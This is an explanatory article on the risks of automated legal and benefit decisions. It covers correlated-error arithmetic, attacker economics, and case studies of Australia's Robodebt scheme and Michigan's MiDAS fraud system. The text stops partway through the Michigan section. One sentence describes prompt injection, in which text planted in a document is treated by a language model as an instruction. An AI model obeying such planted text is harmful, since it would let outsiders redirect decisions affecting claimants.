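# Security and failure risks of automated adjudication at scale

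## What automated adjudication is, and why the number of cases changes the risk

Adjudication means deciding an individual case under the law, such as whether a claimant qualifies for unemployment benefit, a taxpayer owes a debt, or an asylum seeker may stay. Judges do some of this work, but officials in benefit offices, tax authorities and immigration agencies do much more of it, usually working from a file. In automated adjudication, software decides the case or drafts the decision that a human then signs.

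Agencies turn to software because the human process is often slow and often wrong. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the COVID-19 pandemic, but fewer than 60% once applications surged. It also reports that nearly half of the 2022 refusals under SNAP, the main American food-assistance programme, were incorrect or came without proper notice.

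Replacing a thousand officials with one program changes how far a mistake spreads, as well as how fast cases are decided. An official who misreads a rule affects only the cases they handle, but a program with the same misreading gives the wrong answer to everyone whose case depends on that rule.

### Four roles for software

Automated adjudication can involve software to very different degrees. Martin and colleagues rank nine uses of software in unemployment claims by their likely influence on the outcome, from gathering documents into one file to deciding the claim outright. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four roles: sorting cases, recommending an outcome, drafting the decision, and deciding alone.

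Much sorting is clerical, as when an agency groups similar files so that one examiner can work through them together. But a sorting program can also flag a claim as suspected fraud, and if nobody investigates further, the flag decides the claim. A false positive, meaning an innocent person or valid claim that the system wrongly flags, then does harm at the sorting stage. Brazil's Federal Supreme Court also uses a sorting tool, named Victor, to identify the appeals that meet its public-interest test for review. Sabra, in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*, thinks the tool arguably decides which cases the court admits.

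Researchers have studied recommending more than any other role, because American courts have long used risk scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed that research and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on what judges do before trial and at sentencing. Judges often override them, which limits the harm from a faulty score, since a recommendation affects a case only if someone follows it. This protection may not carry over to a benefits office, where an examiner with a quota of files has less independent knowledge for checking a recommendation than a judge with the defendant in the room.

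When software helps draft decisions, much depends on whether the person or the software reaches a result first. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in China has used a language model since June 2024. Sabra reports that the judge there first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. An unemployment office reverses this order if its software proposes a result for an examiner to approve. Some judges also draft with language models outside any official system. In a UNESCO survey that Sabra cites, 41% of judges had used language models such as ChatGPT for work and 6% used AI output without verifying it, while only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. Judges who privately consult the same chatbot are exposed to the same faults, even if no court has bought it.

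In the last role, the system decides alone. Michigan's unemployment system worked this way when it falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. As of 2026, benefit agencies decide some claims by machine, while courts generally require a human signature, with exceptions such as Germany's automated payment orders. Sabra found no fully autonomous system that issues final court judgments anywhere in the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Courts' use of AI short of full autonomy varies a good deal. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts that build their own generative tools, Chinese courts that generate draft judgments, and a cautious and fragmented American judiciary. A signature shows who is responsible for a decision, but not how much of the deciding the signer did.

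### Written rules and learned models

Programmers build these systems in two ways. In a hand-written rule system, someone translates the statute into explicit conditions, such as "if the claimant earned more than this amount over the past year and did not resign, then pay." In a learned model, developers fit a mathematical function to past examples instead of writing the conditions themselves, and keep the version that makes the smallest prediction errors. Language models are very large models of this kind. Many tools that people call AI fall between the two. The Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial, adds up nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers appear to have taken the weights from an ordinary statistical regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

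Written rules and learned models fail in different ways. A lawyer can compare a written rule with the statute, and the rule always gives the same answer to the same facts. Its typical fault is a misreading of the law, applied consistently. Statutes leave gaps that code cannot, so the programmer has to fill them with assumptions. A learned model contains no written rule for a lawyer to check. Its faults come from its training data or from changes in the world since training. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document so that the model treats it as an instruction instead of as material to read.

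A defect in a rule, a line of code, a model or a data source can be a shared fault, which is a single defect that causes many wrong decisions. Those wrong decisions together are a correlated failure.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, and each has a 1% chance of being decided wrongly. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, the agency should expect about 1,000 wrong decisions. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the actual count strays from the expected one, is about 31, so the total each year will be between 900 and 1,100. The agency can budget for that many errors and staff an appeals office to handle them.

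Suppose instead that the software has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that causes an error in every case, and otherwise makes no errors. The expected number of errors is still 1,000 a year, but the actual number is 100,000 in one year out of a hundred, on average, and zero in the others. The standard deviation is about 9,950.

Most real systems lie between these extremes, and one formula covers the whole range. Write N for the number of cases, p for the chance that any one is wrong, and r for the correlation between the errors in any two cases, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

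Var = N p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) r)

*Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives the formula for standardised variables. For adjudication, each case counts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, which gives N variables, each with variance p(1 − p). The covariances of every case with every other case add N(N − 1) terms, each equal to r p(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives the formula. Survey statisticians call the final factor the design effect and use it, as in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, to correct for the tendency of people from the same cluster to resemble one another.

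Correlation between errors matters more as the caseload grows, because the number of pairs of cases grows with the square of the caseload. A correlation of 0.01 would have a negligible effect in an office with ten cases, but with 100,000 cases it raises the standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions from 31 to about 995. This correlation can be modeled by letting the error rate vary from year to year around its 1% average, as the beta-binomial model in the survey literature does. With a correlation of 0.01, roughly one year in twenty would then bring more than 3,000 wrong decisions.

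The table keeps the error rate at 1% and changes only the number of cases.

| Cases | Expected errors | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, r = 0.01 | Standard deviation, one fault spoils all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 995 | 9,950 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 315 | 99,500 | 995,000 |

Independent errors average out as the number of cases grows. Their spread is about a third of the expected number of errors in the small office and about a third of one percent of that number in the huge one. Adding cases does not average out correlated errors, and with r at 0.01 the spread stays about as large as the expected number.

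Dividing the cases helps substantially only if they are split among many deciders. If 200 judges each decide 500 of the 100,000 cases, and each has an independent 1% risk of being wrong about all 500, the standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions is about 704. Splitting the cases equally between two programs still leaves it at about 7,040. That figure also assumes that the programs' faults are unrelated, which is doubtful if they use the same algorithm or algorithms derived from a common source.

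The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of cases, but a real fault usually affects only one class of people, such as everyone with irregular earnings. An agency also cannot easily estimate r from experience. A system with a 1% chance of total failure each year has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence that the system is safe.

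### What an attacker gains from scale

The faults described so far were accidents, but attackers can also exploit faults deliberately. In *Class Breaks* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier explains that a class break is a vulnerability that defeats a whole class of systems at once. In his example, a burglar who picks a mechanical lock must start again at the next door, but a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock can let one key card open every door. Schneier compares the two situations to kinds of insurance. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes a year, while a flood or an earthquake hits the whole neighbourhood or nobody. The third and last columns of the table show the same contrast. A class break differs from a flood, however, because attackers look for the weakest point in the defences.

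*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) gives a simple model of why attackers would look hardest at a large system. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and developing a way to use it. The profit from all victims grows with the number of users, but the cost hardly does. An attack on an application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one on an application with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore tend to leave small targets alone.

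Having to repeat work for each victim can make an attack unprofitable at scale. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost is almost independent of the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which require work on each person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. An attacker who learns one dog's name may get into one account, but learning a million of them would cost far more than the accounts would bring in.

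An example with invented figures shows how this applies to adjudication. A fraudster spends $200,000 working out what kind of forged payslip passes an agency's automatic check, and each successful claim pays $1,000. If the agency handles 100 such claims a year, the scheme loses money that year even if every claim is fraudulent. If it handles 100,000, the fraudster can slip in 1,000 forgeries and make a profit of $800,000. If human examiners did the checking instead, the fraudster might have to spend $10,000 preparing for each one and get only five forgeries through before that examiner grew suspicious. The fraudster would then lose $5,000 per examiner, and any examiner might also raise the alarm.

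The 1% in the worked example was therefore too low. The example treated the chance of a shared fault as constant, but attackers become more interested as the number of cases and the money at stake grow, so a larger catastrophe is also more likely. The protection that variety gives may also be shrinking. If language models make it easy to tailor a deception to each reader, a varied group of human adjudicators becomes easier to fool, though the attacker still has to fool them one at a time.

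### The case for one system

Human adjudicators are inconsistent. The best-known evidence comes from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions at all four levels of the process, including 133,000 by asylum officers and 140,000 by immigration judges. Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. Clerks assign the cases at random, so differences in merit are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Outcomes also correlated with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

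The spread has not narrowed since. TRAC, a nonpartisan American data project, reports in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) that over the six years to August 2025, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York.

A single system would end this lottery. It would treat like cases alike, and the agency could test it as a whole, which nobody can do with several hundred judges. It would also be far easier to repair. If a fault spoils 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad case. Once someone has traced the cause, one correction protects every later claimant, whereas correcting a human slip fixes only one file. These advantages are real, and anyone who objects to automation because of its errors should also account for the Miami figures.

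However, consistent decisions can still be wrong. Two judges with grant rates of 5% and 88% cannot both be right about like cases, but the figures do not show which one is wrong, and a program built on the harsher judge's record would repeat that judge's errors uniformly. Sabra adds that law develops partly because judges depart from earlier decisions, and that software may stop this development. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, the legal scholars who conducted the asylum study, rejected quotas as a way to force uniformity and recommended better training and more independent appellate review. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration scholar who replied to them, went further. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that he warned against drastic remedies and believed some inconsistency has to be tolerated.

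Human deciders can also fail together. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, after 279 judges had left or lost their posts in under two years. Turnover does not fully explain this rate, because three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026 had also become more likely to deny claims, by 33 percentage points on average. Changes in the caseload and in immigration policy may explain part of the shift, and a higher denial rate does not by itself show that judges are making more errors. But a government that hires, dismisses and instructs its adjudicators can push r well above zero without software.

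### Safeguards and legal questions

Agencies and courts have five main defences against wrong decisions. An audit samples, tests or inspects decisions or the system itself, before or after use. Redundancy has a second system or person decide the same case, so that one can catch the other's error. In human review, a person reviews the machine's output before it takes effect. An appeal lets someone affected by the decision ask a human body to decide the case again. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precisely written specification.

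People disagree about how much of this a given tool needs. Martin and colleagues argue that scrutiny should rise with the autonomy of the software, and that heavy procedure for a harmless tool only prolongs the backlog. They propose that agencies regularly pull a random sample of outputs for people to check. Tying scrutiny to autonomy is sensible, but the arithmetic above suggests that it should also depend on how many cases pass through the component. Text-recognition software that misreads one date format has almost no autonomy, but it can put the same error into every file that uses the format.

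A decision's legal legitimacy is a separate matter from its accuracy. It depends on whether the body that made the decision, or the machine it relied on, had legal authority to do so, whether it followed a fair procedure, whether it gave reasons the person can understand, and whether that person can challenge the decision. American lawyers treat much of this under due process, the right to notice, to the reasons and to a fair hearing before or soon after the state takes something away. European law adds special rules for decisions made without a human. Under the leading American case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the amount of process required depends on the risk of error. Read as a rule about the average case, it would treat the two agencies in the worked example alike, since each claimant faces a 1% risk under either. The agencies differ only in the bad year, when 100,000 people need to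 challenge decisions at once and the appeals office has staff for 1,000.

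## Australia's Robodebt scheme: one unlawful rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, claimed money from about 433,000 people using a method of estimating earnings that welfare law did not allow. The software worked as its designers intended, and nobody attacked the system.

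### How averaging produced debts

The amount of an Australian benefit depends on the recipient's income in each fortnight. Recipients therefore reported their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks, and someone with irregular work might be due a different amount each time. The tax office's figures were totals for longer periods. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a first class-action settlement, describes how the department put the two sets of records together:

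1. The system took a person's employment income from the tax office's records and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period under review.
2. It compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income by a set date.
4. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, it recalculated the benefit from the averaged income and sent a second letter demanding any overpayment as a debt.
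5. If the person did not pay, the department could take the money from their tax refund or bank account, sue them, or add a penalty.

The department often averaged income over whatever employment period the employer had given, rather than a full year of 26 fortnights. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, explained this in its 2023 report on the scheme, in a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia.

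An example with invented figures shows how income averaging can produce a false debt. Someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. The person truthfully reports no income and correctly receives A$600. The tax office has a total of A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$800 above the threshold and would reduce the benefit by A$400. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and demands A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

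Accurate employment dates would have prevented that debt, but they do not help someone whose pay varies within a job. Suppose a casual worker stays registered with Centrelink all year and alternates between earning A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. The worker should receive no benefit in the first fortnight and the full A$600 in the second. Averaging treats the worker as earning A$1,000 in each, which gives a benefit of A$200 per fortnight, or A$400 per pair. Even after crediting the fortnights in which averaging is too generous, the method produces a false debt of A$200 per pair, or A$2,600 for the year.

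Averaging gives the right total only if every extra dollar of income reduces the benefit by the same amount. Under the invented rule, the first A$200 has no effect, and earnings above A$1,400 have no further effect because the benefit is already zero. Averaging can therefore create false debts when income swings above A$1,400, but it understates the benefit reduction when income swings only below A$200. For example, someone who alternates between earning A$800 and nothing should lose A$300 of benefit in each pair of fortnights, but would lose only A$200 on the average of A$400. The method was therefore unreliable in both directions, but the scheme used it only to find overpayments.

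Irregular earnings are common among people who need benefits. Peter Whiteford, an Australian National University professor who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. An Australian who finishes a degree in November and starts a full-time job has months of study and months of salary in the same tax year, much like the person in the first example.

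### The check that disappeared

Since 2004, the department had nationally run an earlier program that compared Centrelink's records with the tax office's and flagged about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the highest-risk ones each year and left the rest, because investigating by hand cost too much. The department began moving the work to an online system in July 2016 and expected to send about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of cases its staff had previously investigated in a year.

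The earlier program treated a discrepancy as a reason for an official to look into a case, but Robodebt treated it as a debt unless the recipient disproved it. In terms of the four roles of software, the department let a sorting tool decide. Recipients now had to find the evidence, sometimes for work done years before, since the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. Murphy notes that people often had great difficulty producing old payslips, bank statements or letters from former employers. A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 saw a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

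The matching had some value as a source of leads. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that the government calculated largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. Murphy thought their claims for compensation were weak. Their cases suggest that the department could have used the same data lawfully if it had obtained evidence before raising each debt.

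The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion through averaging, or about A$4,070 on average from each of the 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. When it announced refunds in May 2020, it said it would refund 470,000 debts. The sums could be large for people on low incomes. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 from the bank account of a Melbourne woman, Felicity de Somerville, without warning in 2017. In objections to the first settlement, people told the court about severe anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and one mother wrote that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money she believed he did not owe.

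### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

Each debt letter included information about the right to a review. Recipients could eventually take their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could decide it afresh. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

A tribunal member could rule on the debt in front of them but could not change the software. The department could have accepted the tribunal's reasoning and stopped averaging, or appealed to a court for a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. It did neither, and Murphy concluded that either course could have avoided the hardship that followed.

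At the average size of a debt, losing these 29 cases would have cost the department about A$118,000, while losing a single case in court would have threatened the whole A$1.763 billion. An agency in that position has a financial reason to accept individual defeats and avoid a binding judgment, whether or not its officials plan it that way.

Other claimants gained little from the rulings because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-instance social security decisions. Someone who received a debt letter in 2018 could not easily find out that others had already successfully challenged the same calculation. Each appellant had to make the argument again, and most recipients never appealed.

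The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces an adviser's account of a client, a disability pensioner with a brain injury, whose appeal was before the tribunal. Debt collectors kept calling her even though the department had noted on her record that recovery should pause. Staff first suggested that the calls were probably a scam, then admitted that a computer was making them and that they could not override it.

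If a tribunal finds the rule itself unlawful, every debt calculated with it is in doubt, and a single well-reasoned decision should be enough to prompt a review of all of them. An appeals system designed for independent errors has no step that triggers such a review.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-instance decisions, and that Services Australia stop pursuing a debt while it is under review, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. These measures would help, but the first still depends on officials acting on what they learn. A stronger version would automatically suspend a rule after a small number of rulings against it,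 until a court or parliament settled the matter.

### The legal test

Before a government can demand repayment of a benefit, a statute has to create the debt, and the decision-maker needs evidence that the person owes it. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a debt arose when someone received a benefit they were not entitled to, and entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Dividing a year's income by 26 does not show what a person earned in any one fortnight unless other evidence shows that their pay was steady. Robodebt therefore failed because it lacked both legal authority and evidence. That result did not depend on a constitutional right to due process of the kind American claimants rely on.

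The first court declaration to this effect came in *Amato v Commonwealth* on 27 November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. The government consented to the declaration instead of defending the debt. The court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not satisfy them that Amato owed the amount claimed.

The larger class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, had begun eight days earlier. The parties settled on the first day of the trial in November 2020, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. His declarations define the invalid decisions more exactly. A debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government relied only on tax data averaged over a longer period to assume that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.

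Averaging could still be lawful under this test, for example if a contract showed that someone had earned the same salary every fortnight. The test also did not depend on whether a computer did the work. An official who applied the same rule with a calculator would have made equally invalid decisions, and requiring an official to sign every letter would not have made the debts lawful.

The declarations concern the basis for each debt and leave open whether the person had been overpaid. During the case, the government argued that some of the people it had pursued did owe money, which would entitle it to keep what it had collected. Because the parties settled, the court never had to decide how many of the 433,000 people owed the full amount, part of it or nothing. Accuracy is separate from legal legitimacy, since the state has no right to collect even a correct amount if the official had no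 lawful basis for reaching it.

The first settlement required the government to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. This was in addition to the government's earlier promise to cancel the A$1.763 billion in debts and refund the A$751 million it had collected.

### What officials knew

In late 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its in-house lawyers about the idea. They pointed out that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not comply. According to the Royal Commission's account, quoted by Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and that the method of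 assessing income would not change. It did not mention averaging.

The Cabinet approved the scheme in a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Royal Commission, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, knew that the plan involved averaging and that his department had advised that the plan needed legislation. The Commission concluded that he allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that advice had apparently changed.

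The court that approved the first settlement had little access to this history. Justice Murphy thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as an enormous blunder. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by acting unlawfully while knowing of, or being recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the harm.

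The parties reached a second agreement in July 2025 and signed the deed in September. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation, A$60 million for running the scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. People from whom the government collected averaged debts can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or seek more through an individual assessment. If a Robodebt helped to cause someone's death, relatives and others close to that person can also claim for a psychiatric illness resulting from the death. If the government pays the full amount, refunds and the two settlements will come to about A$1.41 billion, nearly twice what the scheme collected through averaging.

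Unlike the first settlement, this one requires people to register. The original scheme had similarly depended on people answering a letter. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a registration deadline of 6 March 2026, which the court later relaxed for some latecomers. About 116,000 people have registered, fewer than a fifth of the number in the class action in 2021. Not everyone in the class was eligible for money, and some may have decided a claim was not worth the trouble. But one objector reasonably pointed out that many of the people affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register.

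The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) published its findings about six people on 11 March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The other four, including Morrison, did not engage in corrupt conduct. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

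These findings are narrower than the criticism in the second settlement judgment. Beach thought the case for misfeasance was especially strong from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, but he did not have to rule on any official's liability because the case settled. The NACC examined only particular events and applied the definition of corruption in its own statute. Its decision to clear four people of corruption therefore does not show that they ran the scheme lawfully or competently.

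### Which safeguards could have caught it

Better programming would not have prevented the unlawful debts, because the unlawful rule was in the specification. Testers who compared the software with its specification would have found that it averaged income as instructed. Formal verification, which French researchers have applied to tax and benefit law, could have proved that it did so for every possible input. A redundant second program written from the same specification would have produced the same debts.

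An audit could have exposed the problem if the auditors had used better evidence than the system did. If only one averaged debt in ten was wrong, checking a random sample of 30 against payslips would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong debt. Auditors who recalculated the same 30 debts from tax-office totals would have found no errors.

The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was the closest thing to an outside audit while the scheme was running. Its report recommended clearer letters, more help with gathering evidence and a warning that averaged debts might be less accurate. These changes would have been sensible for a lawful scheme, but they left the unlawful rule in place. Wilson's deception shows that such an audit can fail because an investigator who relies on the agency for information about its legal position is not really independent of it. The Royal Commission into the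 Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies be legally required to assist the Ombudsman and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information.

Human review would have worked only if reviewers had to see evidence of fortnightly earnings before approving a debt, because the averaged figures alone would have given them no reason to object. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, checking 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years. More staff could have shortened that, but their cost would have removed much of the expected saving. The department had made the process cheap by omitting the check of fortnightly earnings, which would have made the debts lawful.

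Publishing the rule in plain language before launch would have been much cheaper. A welfare lawyer or a casual worker could have understood the error without reading any code. Whiteford recognised it from outside government, and in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* he recalls warning about it in 2017 and thinking that "they can't possibly have done that".

Legal review caught the unlawful rule in 2014, before it had harmed anyone, but failed to stop it because the Cabinet never received the warning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need legislation, include any legal advice on that question, and record whether the government's own solicitor agrees with it. This is probably its most valuable recommendation for preventing a repeat, because it applies before the first letter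 is sent. But it covers only new proposals that go to the Cabinet, and an agency can also introduce an unlawful rule through a software update that no minister sees.

### Australian law on automated decisions since the scheme

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automated decisions in general. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, under which people would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain their automated processes in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical design and fairness.

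A government can consider a reform without adopting it. Other changes have gone further. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported that the government was already replacing the Administrative Appeals Tribunal by 2023. The NACC states that the recommendations to improve the budget process and agencies' responses to the Ombudsman have since been implemented, and it thought them sufficient to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it had found.

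Those reforms address officials who mislead the Cabinet or an investigator, but they do less about an honest official who misreads a statute and puts the mistake into software. In March 2026, nearly three years after the Royal Commission's report, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decision-making in government (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

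## Michigan's unemployment system: false fraud findings, then mass fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, almost two years before Robodebt began in Australia. Like Robodebt, it compared benefit claims with earnings records and left claimants to explain any mismatch. Robodebt mainly demanded repayment, but MiDAS also issued findings of intentional fraud, and the penalties could make the bill five times as large. The agency turned off these automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Within five years it had the opposite problem, paying many claims that criminals filed in stolen names during the COVID-19 pandemic.

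### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages an employer had paid and what the claimant had told the agency. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and the others had 14.

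If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. MiDAS also treated certain answers as proof of fraud, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. It reached these findings by following the agency's "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules that could not establish what a claimant had intended.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It sent a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. After 30 days without an appeal, it sent another demand with interest added. If the claimant still did not pay, MiDAS had the federal and state tax authorities divert the claimant's tax refunds, and the agency then took money from their wages.

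Many of the discrepancies were not real. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone earned income during a quarter but reported none for one or more weeks of it. Someone who lost a job partway through a quarter and truthfully reported nothing afterwards could appear to have hidden wages. The agency had adopted "income spreading" for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. This method averaged income as Robodebt did, but over a shorter period.

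Northern Express reported a related case, that of a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income, while the employer reported her actual pay for each week. The figures did not match, so MiDAS issued a fraud finding against her. She needed a year and a half to overturn it.

Even a real overpayment is weak evidence of fraud. Gilman, an expert quoted in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, attributes most overpayments to mistakes that workers or employers make on complicated forms. The law treats those mistakes differently from deliberate deception, but MiDAS had no way to tell them apart.

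### What the state's own reviews found

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The often-repeated figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from this review. It covers only cases the computer decided alone, so it is not an error rate for all fraud findings of the period.

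A fuller review ended in August 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that it had started and then referred to an investigator. MIRS News Service put the total at 43,928 reversals, or about 70% of the cases. The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million.

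The cases in the full review, including those already settled on appeal, involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an earlier estimate of about 40,000, which people still cite. Both numbers include people whom the agency rightly accused. One person could have several cases, so we cannot infer from the number of reversals how many people were innocent.

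The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, said that most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than the 93% figure suggests. Its worst error was to treat what were often honest mistakes as fraud and add a penalty of up to four times the debt.

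The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator is some evidence that human involvement helped, but the comparison is not a fair test because the cases that reached investigators may have differed from the rest. The agency also later withdrew more than four in ten of the findings that involved an investigator. One reason may be that staff could use the same logic trees as the software. An examiner who must find fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered will make the same error as the software, however carefully they read the file.

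The records also make it hard to tell how much of the work people did. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the claimants who sued. But each change of status in her file was labeled "batch", which meant an automatic step, and the changes happened within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Why people missed the notices

MiDAS often contacted people long after they had stopped claiming benefits. Government Technology reports that it decided cases going back as far as 2007. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant in the federal lawsuit, received benefits from January to June 2013. The agency opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. A year later, because she had not replied, it found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including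 $28,380 in penalties. Mendyk's questionnaires and notices went to an address where she no longer lived. The agency calculated that she owed $32,748, and it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016.

Both women bore some blame. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, and Mendyk accepted that she should have kept her address up to date and that she had misreported her wages by mistake. But not replying to a letter is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters do it more often than honest people, and someone who never saw the letter would not have replied whether honest or not.

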